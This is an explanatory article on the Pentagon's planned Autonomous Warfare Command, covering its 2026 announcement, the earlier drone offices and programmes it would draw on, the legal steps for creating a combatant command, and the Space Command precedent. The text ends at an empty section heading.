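# The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

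## The announcement of 30 September 2026 and the terms it uses

The Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) is a planned US military headquarters for drones, robots and other autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 in a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia, though many reports about it are dated October. A four-star general or admiral, the highest rank now used in the US military, would lead it. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that its purpose is to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities across the joint force", meaning all the services. The Pentagon (the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since 2025) wants the command in place by 1 October 2027, the first day of the government's 2028 fiscal year.

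The command does not exist yet. As of early December 2026, it had no commander and no law establishing it. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026) and the first new one since Space Command in 2019 (Weeks, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). Some headlines implied that it already existed, including Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), but that article reports that the Pentagon still had to obtain legislation from Congress and that Hegseth promised only that a four-star commander would come "soon". In *Reshaping Defense*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Cancian (2026) judged that all of Hegseth's latest initiatives "face a long process".

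### The speech at Quantico

Hegseth gave the speech, which he called a "State of the Force" address, while the United States was at war with Iran. About 600 people attended, most of them junior officers and noncommissioned officers, according to i24NEWS's *Hegseth unveils drone command, deeper officer cuts in 'State of the Force'* (2026). A year earlier, he had spoken to senior officers at the same base. The Straits Times' *‘No beardos, No weirdos, No wimps’* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, opens with Hegseth's culture-war policies and complaints about the news media, and a reader could easily have missed the command among them.

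*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), the Pentagon's official release, summarised the speech the same day and listed the command as one of six initiatives. The others were new cadet corps at five colleges, a programme to give military bases their own power and better protection, a contest among states to host a large new base, an Office of Religious Affairs, and Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich are to direct. The release specifies that the command is to be a "4-star functional combatant command" by 1 October 2027.

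Hegseth also said the command would have its own authority over manpower, budget and buying, and would create military careers in autonomous warfare for officers and enlisted personnel, as Turse reported in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* (2026). A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare for the command. Turse, who is critical of the plan, complained a week after the speech that the Pentagon had released little about the command apart from bare descriptions and memos by Hegseth.

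### Services and combatant commands

The US military separates building forces from using them. The services, which are the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, recruit and train people, buy their equipment and manage their careers. A combatant command is a joint headquarters that directs forces from several services in operations. Orders for those operations go from the president and the defense secretary to the combatant commander, and the service chiefs are not in that chain of command.

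The Army, for example, recruits an air-defence battery's crew, buys its launchers and trains it at home. Once the battery deploys to the Persian Gulf, the commander of Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, decides what it defends. The Army's link to that headquarters is a component command, the part of a service that works for a combatant command and supplies it with that service's forces.

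Seven of the eleven existing combatant commands are regional, each responsible for a geographic area. Space Command counts as regional because its area is everything from 100 kilometres above sea level upward. The other four are functional, each responsible for one type of work worldwide: special operations, strategic (chiefly nuclear) deterrence, transport, and cyber operations.

AUTOWARCOM would be the fifth functional command, but it is an odd fit with the other four because it would cover a class of equipment that every service and every regional command already uses. Most of the tasks Weeks lists suggest that the new headquarters would prepare drone units for the regional commanders who fight with them, rather than direct those units in battle. The command would coordinate drones, robotics, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons across the military, speed up their purchase and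 deployment, and work to make autonomous warfare a central part of doctrine.

A service ordinarily does most of that, which explains why Hegseth promised the command "service-like authorities". The phrase means powers over budget, buying, training and careers that normally belong to a service. Most combatant commands have few such powers and depend on the services for people and equipment. Special Operations Command is the exception, and has had its own budget and buying powers since the 1980s.

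Hegseth's more modest plan in April 2026 was for a sub-unified command, which is a joint headquarters inside an existing combatant command. US Forces Korea, for example, is part of Indo-Pacific Command, and its commander reports to the Indo-Pacific commander. DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, has also described a proposal for a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command" with special authority over testing and limited authority to buy. The command Hegseth announced in September is at the top tier, level with Central Command, and its promised powers extend to staffing and careers.

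### One-way, attritable, autonomous

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it strikes. The smallest are hobby-sized quadcopters, which a pilot steers into a vehicle or trench using the drone's camera. The Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities in large numbers, is a propeller-driven aircraft that can fly well over a thousand kilometres. It does roughly the same job as a cruise missile at a far lower price, but it is slower and carries a smaller warhead.

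"Attritable" is defence jargon for equipment cheap enough that its owner can afford to lose it in large numbers. This depends more on the owner's budget than on the machine's design, so the same aircraft may be attritable for the United States but not for a small country. Attritable machines can be reusable: a surveillance drone may return from many missions, but its commander accepts that it will eventually be lost.

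Both words matter because of the cost exchange, which compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other side spends or loses because of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defender shoots down a $30,000 drone with a $3 million missile. The defence has worked, but the defender has spent a hundred times what the attacker lost. An attacker with enough drones can repeat this until the defender runs short of missiles.

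The term "autonomous" causes the most confusion. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The governing document is Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued on 25 January 2023, according to an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Analysts disagree about how broad the definition should be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* keeps the test of selecting and engaging targets but would apply it to any software agent that commands weapons, as well as to the weapon itself. Under that definition, a program that assigns targets to a hundred simple drones could be an autonomous weapon system even if none of the drones were.

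Many systems called autonomous do not meet even the narrower definition. A human pilot steers them by radio or through a fibre-optic cable for most of the mission. Software handles some tasks, such as holding the aircraft steady or following a route. On some models, it also keeps the drone on a target the pilot has already chosen if jamming cuts the link in the last seconds. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a publication of the Pentagon's National Defense University, cautions that autonomy in some functions does not make the whole system autonomous. It recommends stating which functions are autonomous and within what limits.

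That advice applies to the command's own name. Its remit is "autonomous and robotic" systems, which include remotely piloted drones and ground robots as well as any weapon that picks its own targets. The number of such systems the Pentagon buys therefore doesn't show how many can attack without a human choosing the target.

### Hegseth's reasons

Hegseth began by arguing that cheap computing, artificial intelligence and advanced commercial manufacturing have spread "low-cost, high precision strike". (He called artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for it.) A guided weapon needs a camera, a processor, a means of navigation and a motor. For decades only military suppliers made versions that were good enough, but makers of phones and hobby aircraft now sell adequate parts by the million, so a poor state or a militia can hit a chosen vehicle or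 building.

Hegseth's second complaint was that the technology is changing faster than the Pentagon's system for buying it. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported this as the problem the command is meant to solve. A weapons programme that takes many years from requirement to delivery is too slow for buying drones whose radios an enemy may learn to jam within months.

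Hegseth compared the mix of weapons that should follow to a storm. The "bolts of lightning" are the existing high-end kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. Turse gives the Tomahawk cruise missile as an example of the expensive weapons Hegseth had in mind. The "steady wind and rain" are mass drones and other attritable systems, which are to "flip the cost exchange" and keep an enemy under constant pressure. Cheap drones would thus join the expensive weapons without replacing them. Weeks, writing for an antiwar site, took the speech to imply that the Pentagon would keep fielding costly platforms such as aircraft carriers.

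In the passage that Vincent quotes, Hegseth argued that the war in Ukraine shows the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", and that no single type of drone wins wars. The fighting there supports this. When jamming made radio-controlled drones unreliable, both armies began flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect, and each side has since looked for ways to counter those. An army with a very large stock of one model would have found much of it out of date. Hegseth proposes to "fuse procurement with operations", so that users, engineers and companies revise the drones together in short cycles. According to Turse, he also suggested testing weapons on battlefields wherever feasible.

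Cheap precision weapons are a reason to buy drones, and rapid adaptation is a reason to change how the Pentagon buys them, but the services could in principle do both under existing headquarters. The case for a twelfth combatant command rests on a separate claim, which i24NEWS quotes: "Lasting change must be anchored in military command structures." The reasoning is that a temporary office loses its money and people when the official backing it leaves, while a four-star headquarters with a budget and a career path tends to stay. Hegseth applied the same reasoning to personnel, announcing that each military department would phase in new occupational specialties for autonomous systems so that people build up knowledge of them over their careers.

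The theory is plausible, but it fits poorly with the lesson from Ukraine about adapting quickly, because a permanent headquarters can become as slow as the system it was supposed to bypass. According to Vincent, Hegseth's answer is to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. Nobody can test whether a four-star command would give up that control until one exists.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

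- 29 April: Hegseth testifies to the House Armed Services Committee on the 2027 budget request. DefenseScoop reports that a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare is "coming soon".
- Around 1 July: Hegseth brings the Pentagon's uncrewed and autonomous programmes together under a single official, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for unmanned systems.
- 30 September: Hegseth announces AUTOWARCOM at Quantico as a full combatant command and names Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, to lead Project Agincourt. A memo released after the speech sets the deadline of 1 October 2027.
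- 9 October: Myers (2026), in *Army’s new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition*, reports on an Army command that is to simplify the buying of autonomous systems.
- 14 October: Hegseth and the civilian heads of the services discuss the plan. Each service will set up a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.
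- 21 October: West and Strasiser address an open letter to the armed forces and industry, with a roadmap to the command. They propose to measure success by how fast a problem in the field gets a working solution that the military can scale up, as *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) recounts.
- Early December: Project Agincourt is two months into its year of preparation. Congress has passed no legislation for the command, and the post of commander is empty.

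## Earlier Pentagon drone offices and programmes

The Pentagon had tried to bring its drone work together before it planned this command. Since August 2023 the department has set up at least eight offices, task forces and programmes to buy, develop or use uncrewed systems. Several have nearly identical names, and two have already passed their work to a successor. The services' own drone programmes, many of them older, have continued throughout.

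### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023. China can put more ships, missiles and people into a war near its coast than the United States can, and Hicks wanted to offset that advantage with attritable machines. The target was "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems for air, land and sea within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, ran the programme. Replicator was also meant to create a fast way of buying that the department could repeat, an aim the Belfer Center at Harvard sees reflected in the name.

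Current and former officials estimated to DefenseScoop (2025) that hundreds of systems had reached troops by the deadline. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military policy, cites the Congressional Research Service for the same estimate. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, according to The Washington Times (2025), so outsiders cannot tell whether the programme reached a tenth of its target or nearly half.

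Officials described the results far more favourably. In August 2024 Hicks called the programme on track, and in June 2025 Hegseth told Congress that it had "made enormous strides". T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase until a few months before the deadline, also thought it was on course when he left, as Maher (2025) reported in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Hegseth's testimony included "thousands more planned" under the 2026 budget, but the target was to have systems in the hands of troops by a certain date, and Replicator missed it.

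Defense One's commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes the failure to the lack of a permanent institutional home and consistent funding. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the military had also struggled to work out how to use some of the systems in the field. These problems are probably connected. DIU could choose a drone and pay for the first batch, but it has no combat units, so a service had to take the drone over, train crews, write tactics and find money for spare parts. A service that had never asked for the drone had little reason to put it ahead of its own programmes.

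Replicator's defenders prefer to judge it by the second aim. Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, told the Wall Street Journal that the unit had wanted to "fill gaps and create a more competitive marketplace", according to the radio station WJBC's summary of the interview. Success on that aim is harder to check than a count of drones. The Pentagon kept seeking drones from commercial makers, but it took the programme away from the office that had worked out how to do so.

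Replicator offers mixed evidence for the planned command. It stalled because it lacked a permanent home, even though the department's second-ranking official personally backed it, which supports Hegseth's case for a four-star headquarters. But it also had a short deadline set from the top, as Project Agincourt does, and still didn't deliver the drones in time.

### Task Force 401 and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

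In the second half of 2025 the Pentagon divided Replicator's work between two new bodies. It gave the Army responsibility for defence against drones. A memo of 27 August 2025 ordered the Army to set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 and to close an older counter-drone office once the task force was in place, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Defense memo orders JIATF 401 under Army leadership* (2025). The task force also absorbed Replicator 2, the programme's counter-drone phase, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Army to lead Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2025).

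Hegseth made Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll responsible for creating the task force, but had it report to the deputy defense secretary. According to Small Wars Journal, the task force combines the development and purchase of equipment, intelligence, electronic warfare and support for operations. Earlier counter-drone bodies had mainly coordinated the work of others. The order also requires a review after 36 months of whether the task force should continue. That review would fall in the second half of 2028, about a year after AUTOWARCOM is due to open.

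The attack drones went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of Special Operations Command. In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire Replicator portfolio had moved there from DIU. (The counter-drone phase had by then gone to Task Force 401.) Because Special Operations Command has its own buying powers, the group would depend less on a service's approval. According to WJBC's summary, DAWG had less than two years to deliver. It started with $225.9 million for 2026, according to Defense One, before the Pentagon asked for far more for 2027.

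DAWG's director described its method to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (Marks, 2026). People who would operate the drones worked beside the engineers, tested the equipment under field conditions to find its limits, and immediately passed back what they learned. Marks had picked them for their experience of similar high-risk work. The group also sorted out overlaps between the services. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, handled bulk purchases, and DAWG was to connect these purchases with current operations and the services' own plans.

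Marks's example of good organisation was Rubicon, a Russian unit that buys its own drones centrally, trains its own operators, invents tactics and works outside normal Russian doctrine. In Ukraine it hunts artillery and supply hubs behind the front. Marks concluded that owning the technology matters less than organising people to use it. The comparison favours a command like AUTOWARCOM more than DAWG, because Rubicon is a fighting unit, while DAWG developed equipment for others to fight with. Marks also assured the senators that "This model works", but the written statement includes no count of drones delivered or measure of time saved.

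### Southern Command's unit and the promise of 29 April

In April 2026 Southern Command (SOUTHCOM), the headquarters for Central America, South America and the Caribbean, announced its own Autonomous Warfare Command. According to SOUTHCOM's release, the unit is to use autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely controlled systems in the region, for example against drug cartels or after natural disasters. DefenseScoop (2026) expected its work to include sea patrols, interceptions, strikes and training exercises. DAWG was to help it find people and equipment before it began work.

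The new unit would use drones but has no role in buying them for the rest of the military. Southern Command's General Francis Donovan, like every regional commander, already had the authority to use whatever uncrewed systems the services supplied. The unit would put those systems under one subordinate.

About a week after that announcement, on 29 April, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare was coming. A sub-unified command sits under a combatant command, but Hegseth did not say publicly which one. Southern Command was an obvious candidate because it had just announced a unit with a matching name. *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), an analysis on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, considered this unlikely because the budget request was too large, and Hegseth's ambitions too wide, for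 a unit confined to one region. It judged Southern Command's unit more useful as an early test of how a military-wide drone headquarters might work with regional commanders.

### The portfolio manager

Two months after the hearing, the Pentagon created an office for buying drones. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a seven-page memo that makes the manager (DRPM-UxS) "the single joint integrator" of the department's uncrewed and autonomous programmes. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026), which broke the story, reports that the Pentagon had already appointed such managers for the Golden Dome missile-defence project, for submarines and for a group of Air Force programmes that includes the B-21 bomber. These posts are meant to take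 a few important purchases out of the normal chain of approvals and put them under one person near the top of the department.

The portfolio includes uncrewed aircraft in the Pentagon's groups 1 to 3, which weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) and range from hobby-sized quadcopters to aircraft as large as the Shahed. It also includes ground robots, most uncrewed boats, swarming software, counter-drone equipment and the online marketplaces where military buyers find drones. The biggest programmes stay with their existing managers. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*, these include the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a jet drone meant to fly alongside fighters, and the Navy's MQ-25 tanker.

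The services keep their programmes and contracting offices but lose final authority over the programmes. In an Army programme for a small attack drone, for example, the Army still employs the staff and signs the contracts. The portfolio manager decides when the drone may pass from one stage of development to the next, sets the technical standards that let it work with other services' equipment, and can stop the Army from issuing it to troops. The manager can also direct changes to the Army's budget request for the programme. If the Army secretary objects, the deputy defense secretary decides.

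Under Hegseth's memo, the portfolio manager's power to assign staff and tasks across the department "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". The manager can therefore decide which drones the military gets, but not how commanders use them.

The memo also placed Task Force 401 and DAWG under the manager. Their directors took on a second role in the new office, but their staff did not move. DAWG's staff remained formally part of Special Operations Command, although the portfolio manager now directed DAWG's missions and money. Task Force 401's remit grew from small aerial drones to uncrewed systems of every kind, including boats and ground vehicles. The memo makes the manager's oversight of Task Force 401, but not of DAWG, subject to a federal law, 10 U.S.C. § 199, which suggests that Hegseth has less freedom to rearrange the task force.

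The office had no director for three months, until Hegseth gave the job to Owen West on 30 September, together with the leadership of Project Agincourt. Under the June memo, the manager was to report to the deputy secretary, Stephen Feinberg, but an official told Vincent that West would report directly to Hegseth (*Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*, 2026).

The delay matters because the memo counts its deadlines from the director's appointment. Within 90 days, the manager must list every service programme that falls under the office, with its cost, schedule and staff. Inside Unmanned Systems expected the list in late September, but it is due around 29 December if the 90 days began with West's appointment. Until then, nobody outside the Pentagon can say exactly what the services have handed over. Breaking Defense could not determine in July what would happen to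 the services' own drone offices, such as the one the Army had recently moved under its aviation buyers.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's new portfolio

DIU lost Replicator in 2025 but regained a large role in the drone effort the following year. Hegseth's June memo made DIU the main point of contact between the portfolio manager and commercial industry. West, then its director, dropped most of its older interests and cut its technology portfolios from seven to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", the networks that pass targets from any sensor to any suitable weapon.

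The autonomous warfare portfolio runs competitions in which companies offer machines to do dangerous jobs in place of troops. It covers air, ground and sea systems, counter-drone equipment and the software that recognises targets in images. Jarred Conley became its director in August 2026, according to *Jarred Conley, David Payne to Lead 2 DIU Portfolios* (Bennet, 2026).

Accounts differ on whom DIU answers to. The Pentagon's press release on the portfolio manager, reproduced in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, lists DIU among the bodies whose drone work the manager oversees directly. The memo itself gives DIU only the liaison role. In October the official who spoke to Vincent said DIU's acting director, Travis Metz, still reported to Hegseth. On that account, DIU and the portfolio manager would both report to Hegseth and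 would have to cooperate on every contract with a commercial drone maker.

### Task Force Autonomous Warfare

DAWG kept its name for about a year. At the Association of the US Army's annual conference in October 2026, Colonel Michael Penn disclosed that it had recently become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare, which reports directly to the portfolio manager, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*. Breaking Defense reported from the same conference that the new body was inside Special Operations Command, according to Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Reports on AUSA 2026, Autonomy Push and Army Modernization Challenges* (2026).

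Both could be right. Under the June memo, DAWG already belonged to one organisation and took direction from another, and the task force may have inherited this arrangement. No published order resolves the question.

Penn commands a smaller team, Task Force Easy, that began under DAWG. It works on small ground vehicles and remotely piloted one-way attack drones, and tries to shorten the time between finding a fault and issuing a better version. Penn complained that American forces adapt new technology more slowly than their enemies do. The team also leads part of Swarm Forge, a project to make drones cooperate, and is forming a group to write tactics and training standards. Those last jobs resemble what Hegseth has promised AUTOWARCOM will do for the whole military.

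The task force may not be the sub-unified command that Hegseth promised in April, though its timing and its location inside a combatant command both fit. DIU's portfolio page, *Autonomous Warfare*, refers to Hegseth's "recent creation" of a sub-unified command and calls the portfolio the command's commercial engine. But the page still names David Payne as the portfolio's acting director, so it probably dates from before Conley's appointment in August, and the task force came to light only in October. The page most likely describes the command promised in April as if it already existed.

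A joint task force is also a lesser organisation than a sub-unified command. Commanders create a task force for a particular job and dissolve it afterwards, whereas a sub-unified command is a standing headquarters. Inside Government Contracts explained in May that a sub-unified command would show industry that the mission was permanent and "not a task force". Inside Unmanned Systems concluded over the summer that Hegseth had delivered the portfolio manager instead of the promised command. He has since announced a full combatant command, which would leave the smaller version with little purpose. On the public evidence, the sub-unified command was never created, and the promise of one did not lead to the task force.

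Three bodies have names that are easy to confuse. Southern Command's Autonomous Warfare Command uses drones in Latin America and the Caribbean. Task Force Autonomous Warfare is DAWG under a new name. AUTOWARCOM is the planned four-star headquarters.

### How the bodies fit together

| Body | Date | Superior | Task | Known fate under AUTOWARCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | August 2023 | DIU, with the deputy defense secretary as sponsor | Field thousands of attritable systems by August 2025 | None: ended in late 2025 |
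| Joint Interagency Task Force 401 | August 2025 | Deputy defense secretary; portfolio manager since June 2026 | Defence against drones | Unannounced; own review due in 2028 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) | Autumn 2025 | Special Operations Command; portfolio manager also from June 2026 | Develop and test attack drones with their operators | None: became Task Force Autonomous Warfare |
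| Southern Command's Autonomous Warfare Command | April 2026 | Southern Command | Use drones in its region | Unannounced |
| Sub-unified command for autonomous warfare | Promised 29 April 2026 | Never named | Never set out in detail | Apparently overtaken by AUTOWARCOM |
| Portfolio manager (DRPM-UxS) | 29 June 2026 | Deputy defense secretary on paper; Hegseth since October | Direct the purchase of most drones and counter-drone systems | Helps prepare the command; later role unannounced |
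| DIU's autonomous warfare portfolio | Mid-2026 | DIU, whose acting director reports to Hegseth | Run competitions among commercial suppliers | Unannounced |
| Task Force Easy | By October 2026 | DAWG at first | Improve small attack drones and ground robots quickly | Unannounced |
| Task Force Autonomous Warfare | By October 2026 | Special Operations Command, the portfolio manager or both | Continue DAWG's work | Unannounced |

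If Southern Command's unit found that a new jammer defeated its drones, Task Force Autonomous Warfare might devise a fix, and DIU might find a company to make it. The portfolio manager would decide whether to buy it, and a service would sign the contract and retrain the crews. Each of these organisations has its own superior, and only the defense secretary and the deputy secretary have authority over all of them. Neither has time to manage a problem this small, so in practice the fix depends on goodwill between offices, and delays at each handover add up.

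The lead on developing attack drones also passed from DIU to DAWG and then to the task force in little more than a year. A drone company that had learned to deal with DIU in the summer of 2025 had to learn how Special Operations Command worked by winter, and by the next summer DIU was again its official point of contact.

Some of this is justified. Southern Command needs someone to run its drones whatever Washington decides, and defending a base against drones takes different equipment from attacking with them. The portfolio manager has already addressed much of the buying problem, at least on paper, without a new law. That leaves a combatant command fewer problems to fix: the link between the people who buy drones and the people who fight with them, along with training, tactics and careers.

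The largest open question is whether the command would absorb the portfolio manager. In his September memo, Hegseth assigned the manager's office to help prepare the command. Bonnie Evangelista, who leads the office's buying, describes the work on LinkedIn as "laying the foundation for the Autonomous Warfare Command" (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*). If the office moves into the command, a four-star officer will control purchases that a civilian now directs. If it stays outside, the commander and the manager will both report to Hegseth and both have a claim on the same drone budget.

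The most recent guidance leaves this undecided. In a memo of 30 November, West and Max Strasiser set deadlines for guidance to the services, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. None of the reported milestones concerns the existing offices. The memo gives the command's approved mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while winning the cost exchange. The mission does not explicitly mention shooting down other countries' drones, so Task Force 401 might stay separate, although cheaper defences would also improve the cost exchange.

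Task Force Autonomous Warfare would be an obvious core for the new headquarters because its operators and engineers already work together. Moving it would take the team away from Special Operations Command, which has hosted the work since 2025. Southern Command's unit presents a different problem because it already answers to a regional commander. Hegseth has not said whether AUTOWARCOM would only supply such units with drones and trained crews or also keep some control over how they fight.

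## How a combatant command is created, and the Space Command precedent

The president can create AUTOWARCOM's headquarters under a 1986 law, but Congress would have to pass legislation to grant some of the powers Hegseth has promised the command. Congress also controls the money, and the Senate must confirm the commander. Reports often state, incorrectly, that Congress must pass a law before the command can exist. On 2 December, for example, Vincent wrote that a new unified combatant command "requires statutory authorization".

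### What the president can do alone

The 1986 law is section 161 of Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Combatant commands*, the president "shall" establish unified and specified combatant commands "to perform military missions" and decide the structure of their forces. A unified command uses forces from at least two military departments, and a specified command normally uses forces from one. The president acts through the defense secretary, with advice from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. Section 161 doesn't list the commands or limit their number, so a president can create another without a new law.

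Presidents have used this power several times. Northern Command opened in 2002 and Africa Command in 2007, both on George W. Bush's orders. Neither has its own statute, and neither do the regional commands for Europe, the Middle East, Latin America and the Indo-Pacific, so more than half of the eleven current unified commands operate without one.

The president sets out each command's missions, and the regional commands' boundaries, in the Unified Command Plan, so the order creating a headquarters does not settle what it will do. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs must review the commands at least every two years and send any proposed changes to the president through the defense secretary, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §161*. Changes to the plan can be contentious because a mission given to one commander often comes from another. For AUTOWARCOM, the plan would have to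 specify, for instance, who allocates drones among the regions when there are too few.

The president must notify Congress and brief it within 60 days after creating a command, but Congress has no veto. PolicyRisk notes an exception when the country is at war or war is imminent, so Trump might not have to meet that deadline if the United States is still fighting Iran when he signs the order.

Under a stricter rule in the fiscal 2026 defense act, the defense secretary must now give Congress at least 60 days' notice before significantly changing a regional command's missions, forces or commander's rank, according to a summary by House Armed Services Committee Democrats. Creating AUTOWARCOM would not trigger the rule because it would be a functional command, but moving a large drone force to it from Indo-Pacific Command might.

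The defense secretary has the power to assign forces. Section 162 of *Title 10—Armed Forces*, published by GovInfo, requires the secretaries of the military departments to assign "specified forces" to combatant commands as the defense secretary directs. Until 2016 the law referred to "all forces", with some exceptions. Any unit not assigned to a combatant command now stays with its service, and only the defense secretary can authorise moving a unit between combatant commands.

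These rules matter more for drones than for most equipment. Suppose an Army brigade assigned to Indo-Pacific Command has a platoon that flies attack drones. Unless the defense secretary directs otherwise, the Indo-Pacific commander commands that platoon. Hegseth could assign it to AUTOWARCOM instead, but the brigade would then depend on another headquarters for part of its firepower. He could also leave the platoon where it is and limit AUTOWARCOM to setting its training standards, and neither choice would need a vote in Congress.

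### What needs Congress

Trump first needs Congress to act on the commander, whom the Senate must confirm. Four-star rank comes with particular posts, and each officer who takes one needs Senate confirmation. Section 164 also requires a combatant commander to be qualified in joint work and to have completed a full joint assignment as a general or admiral. The president can waive both conditions in the national interest, but without a waiver Trump could not promote a colonel who specialized in drones straight into the job.

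The Pentagon can staff a small headquarters by borrowing people and shifting funds within limits that Congress sets, but a permanent headquarters with its own programmes needs appropriations. A new headquarters building would normally need military construction money as well.

The third is any power that existing law reserves for someone else. Under section 164, a combatant commander can direct operations, joint training and logistics, organise the assigned forces, choose subordinate commanders, and approve whatever administration and support the mission requires. These powers do not extend to running a service. Promotion boards, for example, belong by law to the secretaries of the military departments. Hegseth can order the Army to create a specialty for drone operators, but he cannot simply transfer the Army's promotion boards to AUTOWARCOM.

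Project Agincourt's leaders appear to accept this distinction. In a memo of 30 November, they plan talks with Congress about buying powers and service-like authorities, but add that without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent. Hegseth can delegate only the powers he has, and a later secretary could take them back with a memo, which would undercut Hegseth's argument for a permanent command.

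| Step | Who acts | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Create the command | President, under section 161 | No |
| Set its missions | President, through the Unified Command Plan | No |
| Notify and brief Congress | President, within 60 days afterwards, except in wartime | No |
| Assign forces | Defense secretary, within the structure the president sets | No |
| Appoint the commander | President nominates, Senate confirms | No, but the Senate must vote |
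| Fund the command | Congress | Yes, through appropriations |
| Add service-like powers | Defense secretary delegates some, Congress grants the rest | In part |

Hegseth's speech at Quantico completed none of these steps. A defense secretary can announce a combatant command and prepare for it, but section 161 gives the president the power to establish one.

### Space Command

US Space Command, the newest combatant command, shows how far a president can go in creating one without a matching law. An earlier Space Command existed from 1985 until 2002, when the Pentagon merged it into Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces. In August 2018 Congress required a new Space Command in the annual defence act, but only as a subordinate unified command within Strategic Command.

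In a memorandum of 18 December 2018, reproduced on GovInfo, Trump directed the Pentagon to establish Space Command as a "functional Unified Combatant Command", citing section 161. It later became a regional command. The memorandum transferred Strategic Command's space responsibilities to the new headquarters and made it responsible for providing and training joint space forces. It left the full list of the command's powers to the next update of the Unified Command Plan. Trump also told the defense secretary to notify Congress and to recommend officers for Senate confirmation as commander and deputy commander.

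No statute authorised a full Space Command at that point, and existing law required a subordinate command. Congress did not block the change, and it repealed that requirement in December 2019, almost four months after the full command opened.

The first stages went quickly. The Senate confirmed General John Raymond as commander in June 2019, and Space Command opened on 29 August, just over eight months after Trump's order. It began with 287 people from Strategic Command, and its headquarters was eventually to have about 1,400.

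Building a working organisation took much longer. Space Command declared initial operational capability, meaning it could perform a limited part of its mission, in August 2021. It declared full operational capability, meaning it could perform the whole mission, in December 2023, five years after the order and more than four after the opening ceremony.

The choice of a permanent headquarters took longer still. Space Command opened in temporary quarters at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. In January 2021, a week before the end of Trump's first term, the Air Force chose Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, as the preferred permanent site. Colorado's politicians objected. In June 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Air Force had fully or substantially followed only 7 of 21 recommended practices for comparing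 sites. The GAO also found that the process fell significantly short on transparency and credibility.

President Joe Biden decided in July 2023 to keep the headquarters in Colorado, on the grounds that a move would disrupt its work. Trump reversed that decision in September 2025 and chose Huntsville again. By then Space Command had been operating for six years. Its staff worked in several buildings around Colorado Springs, and the GAO had reported earlier that year that keeping the headquarters there permanently would require new construction.

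Project Agincourt's memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for AUTOWARCOM's initial operational capability, a year and a day after Hegseth's announcement. Space Command took 32 months to reach that stage after the president's order. At Space Command's pace, AUTOWARCOM would reach initial capability in the middle of 2029 and full capability in the autumn of 2031, even counting from Hegseth's announcement. But each command defines initial capability for itself, so the Pentagon could meet its deadline with a small staff and a narrow first task.

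### How far the precedent applies

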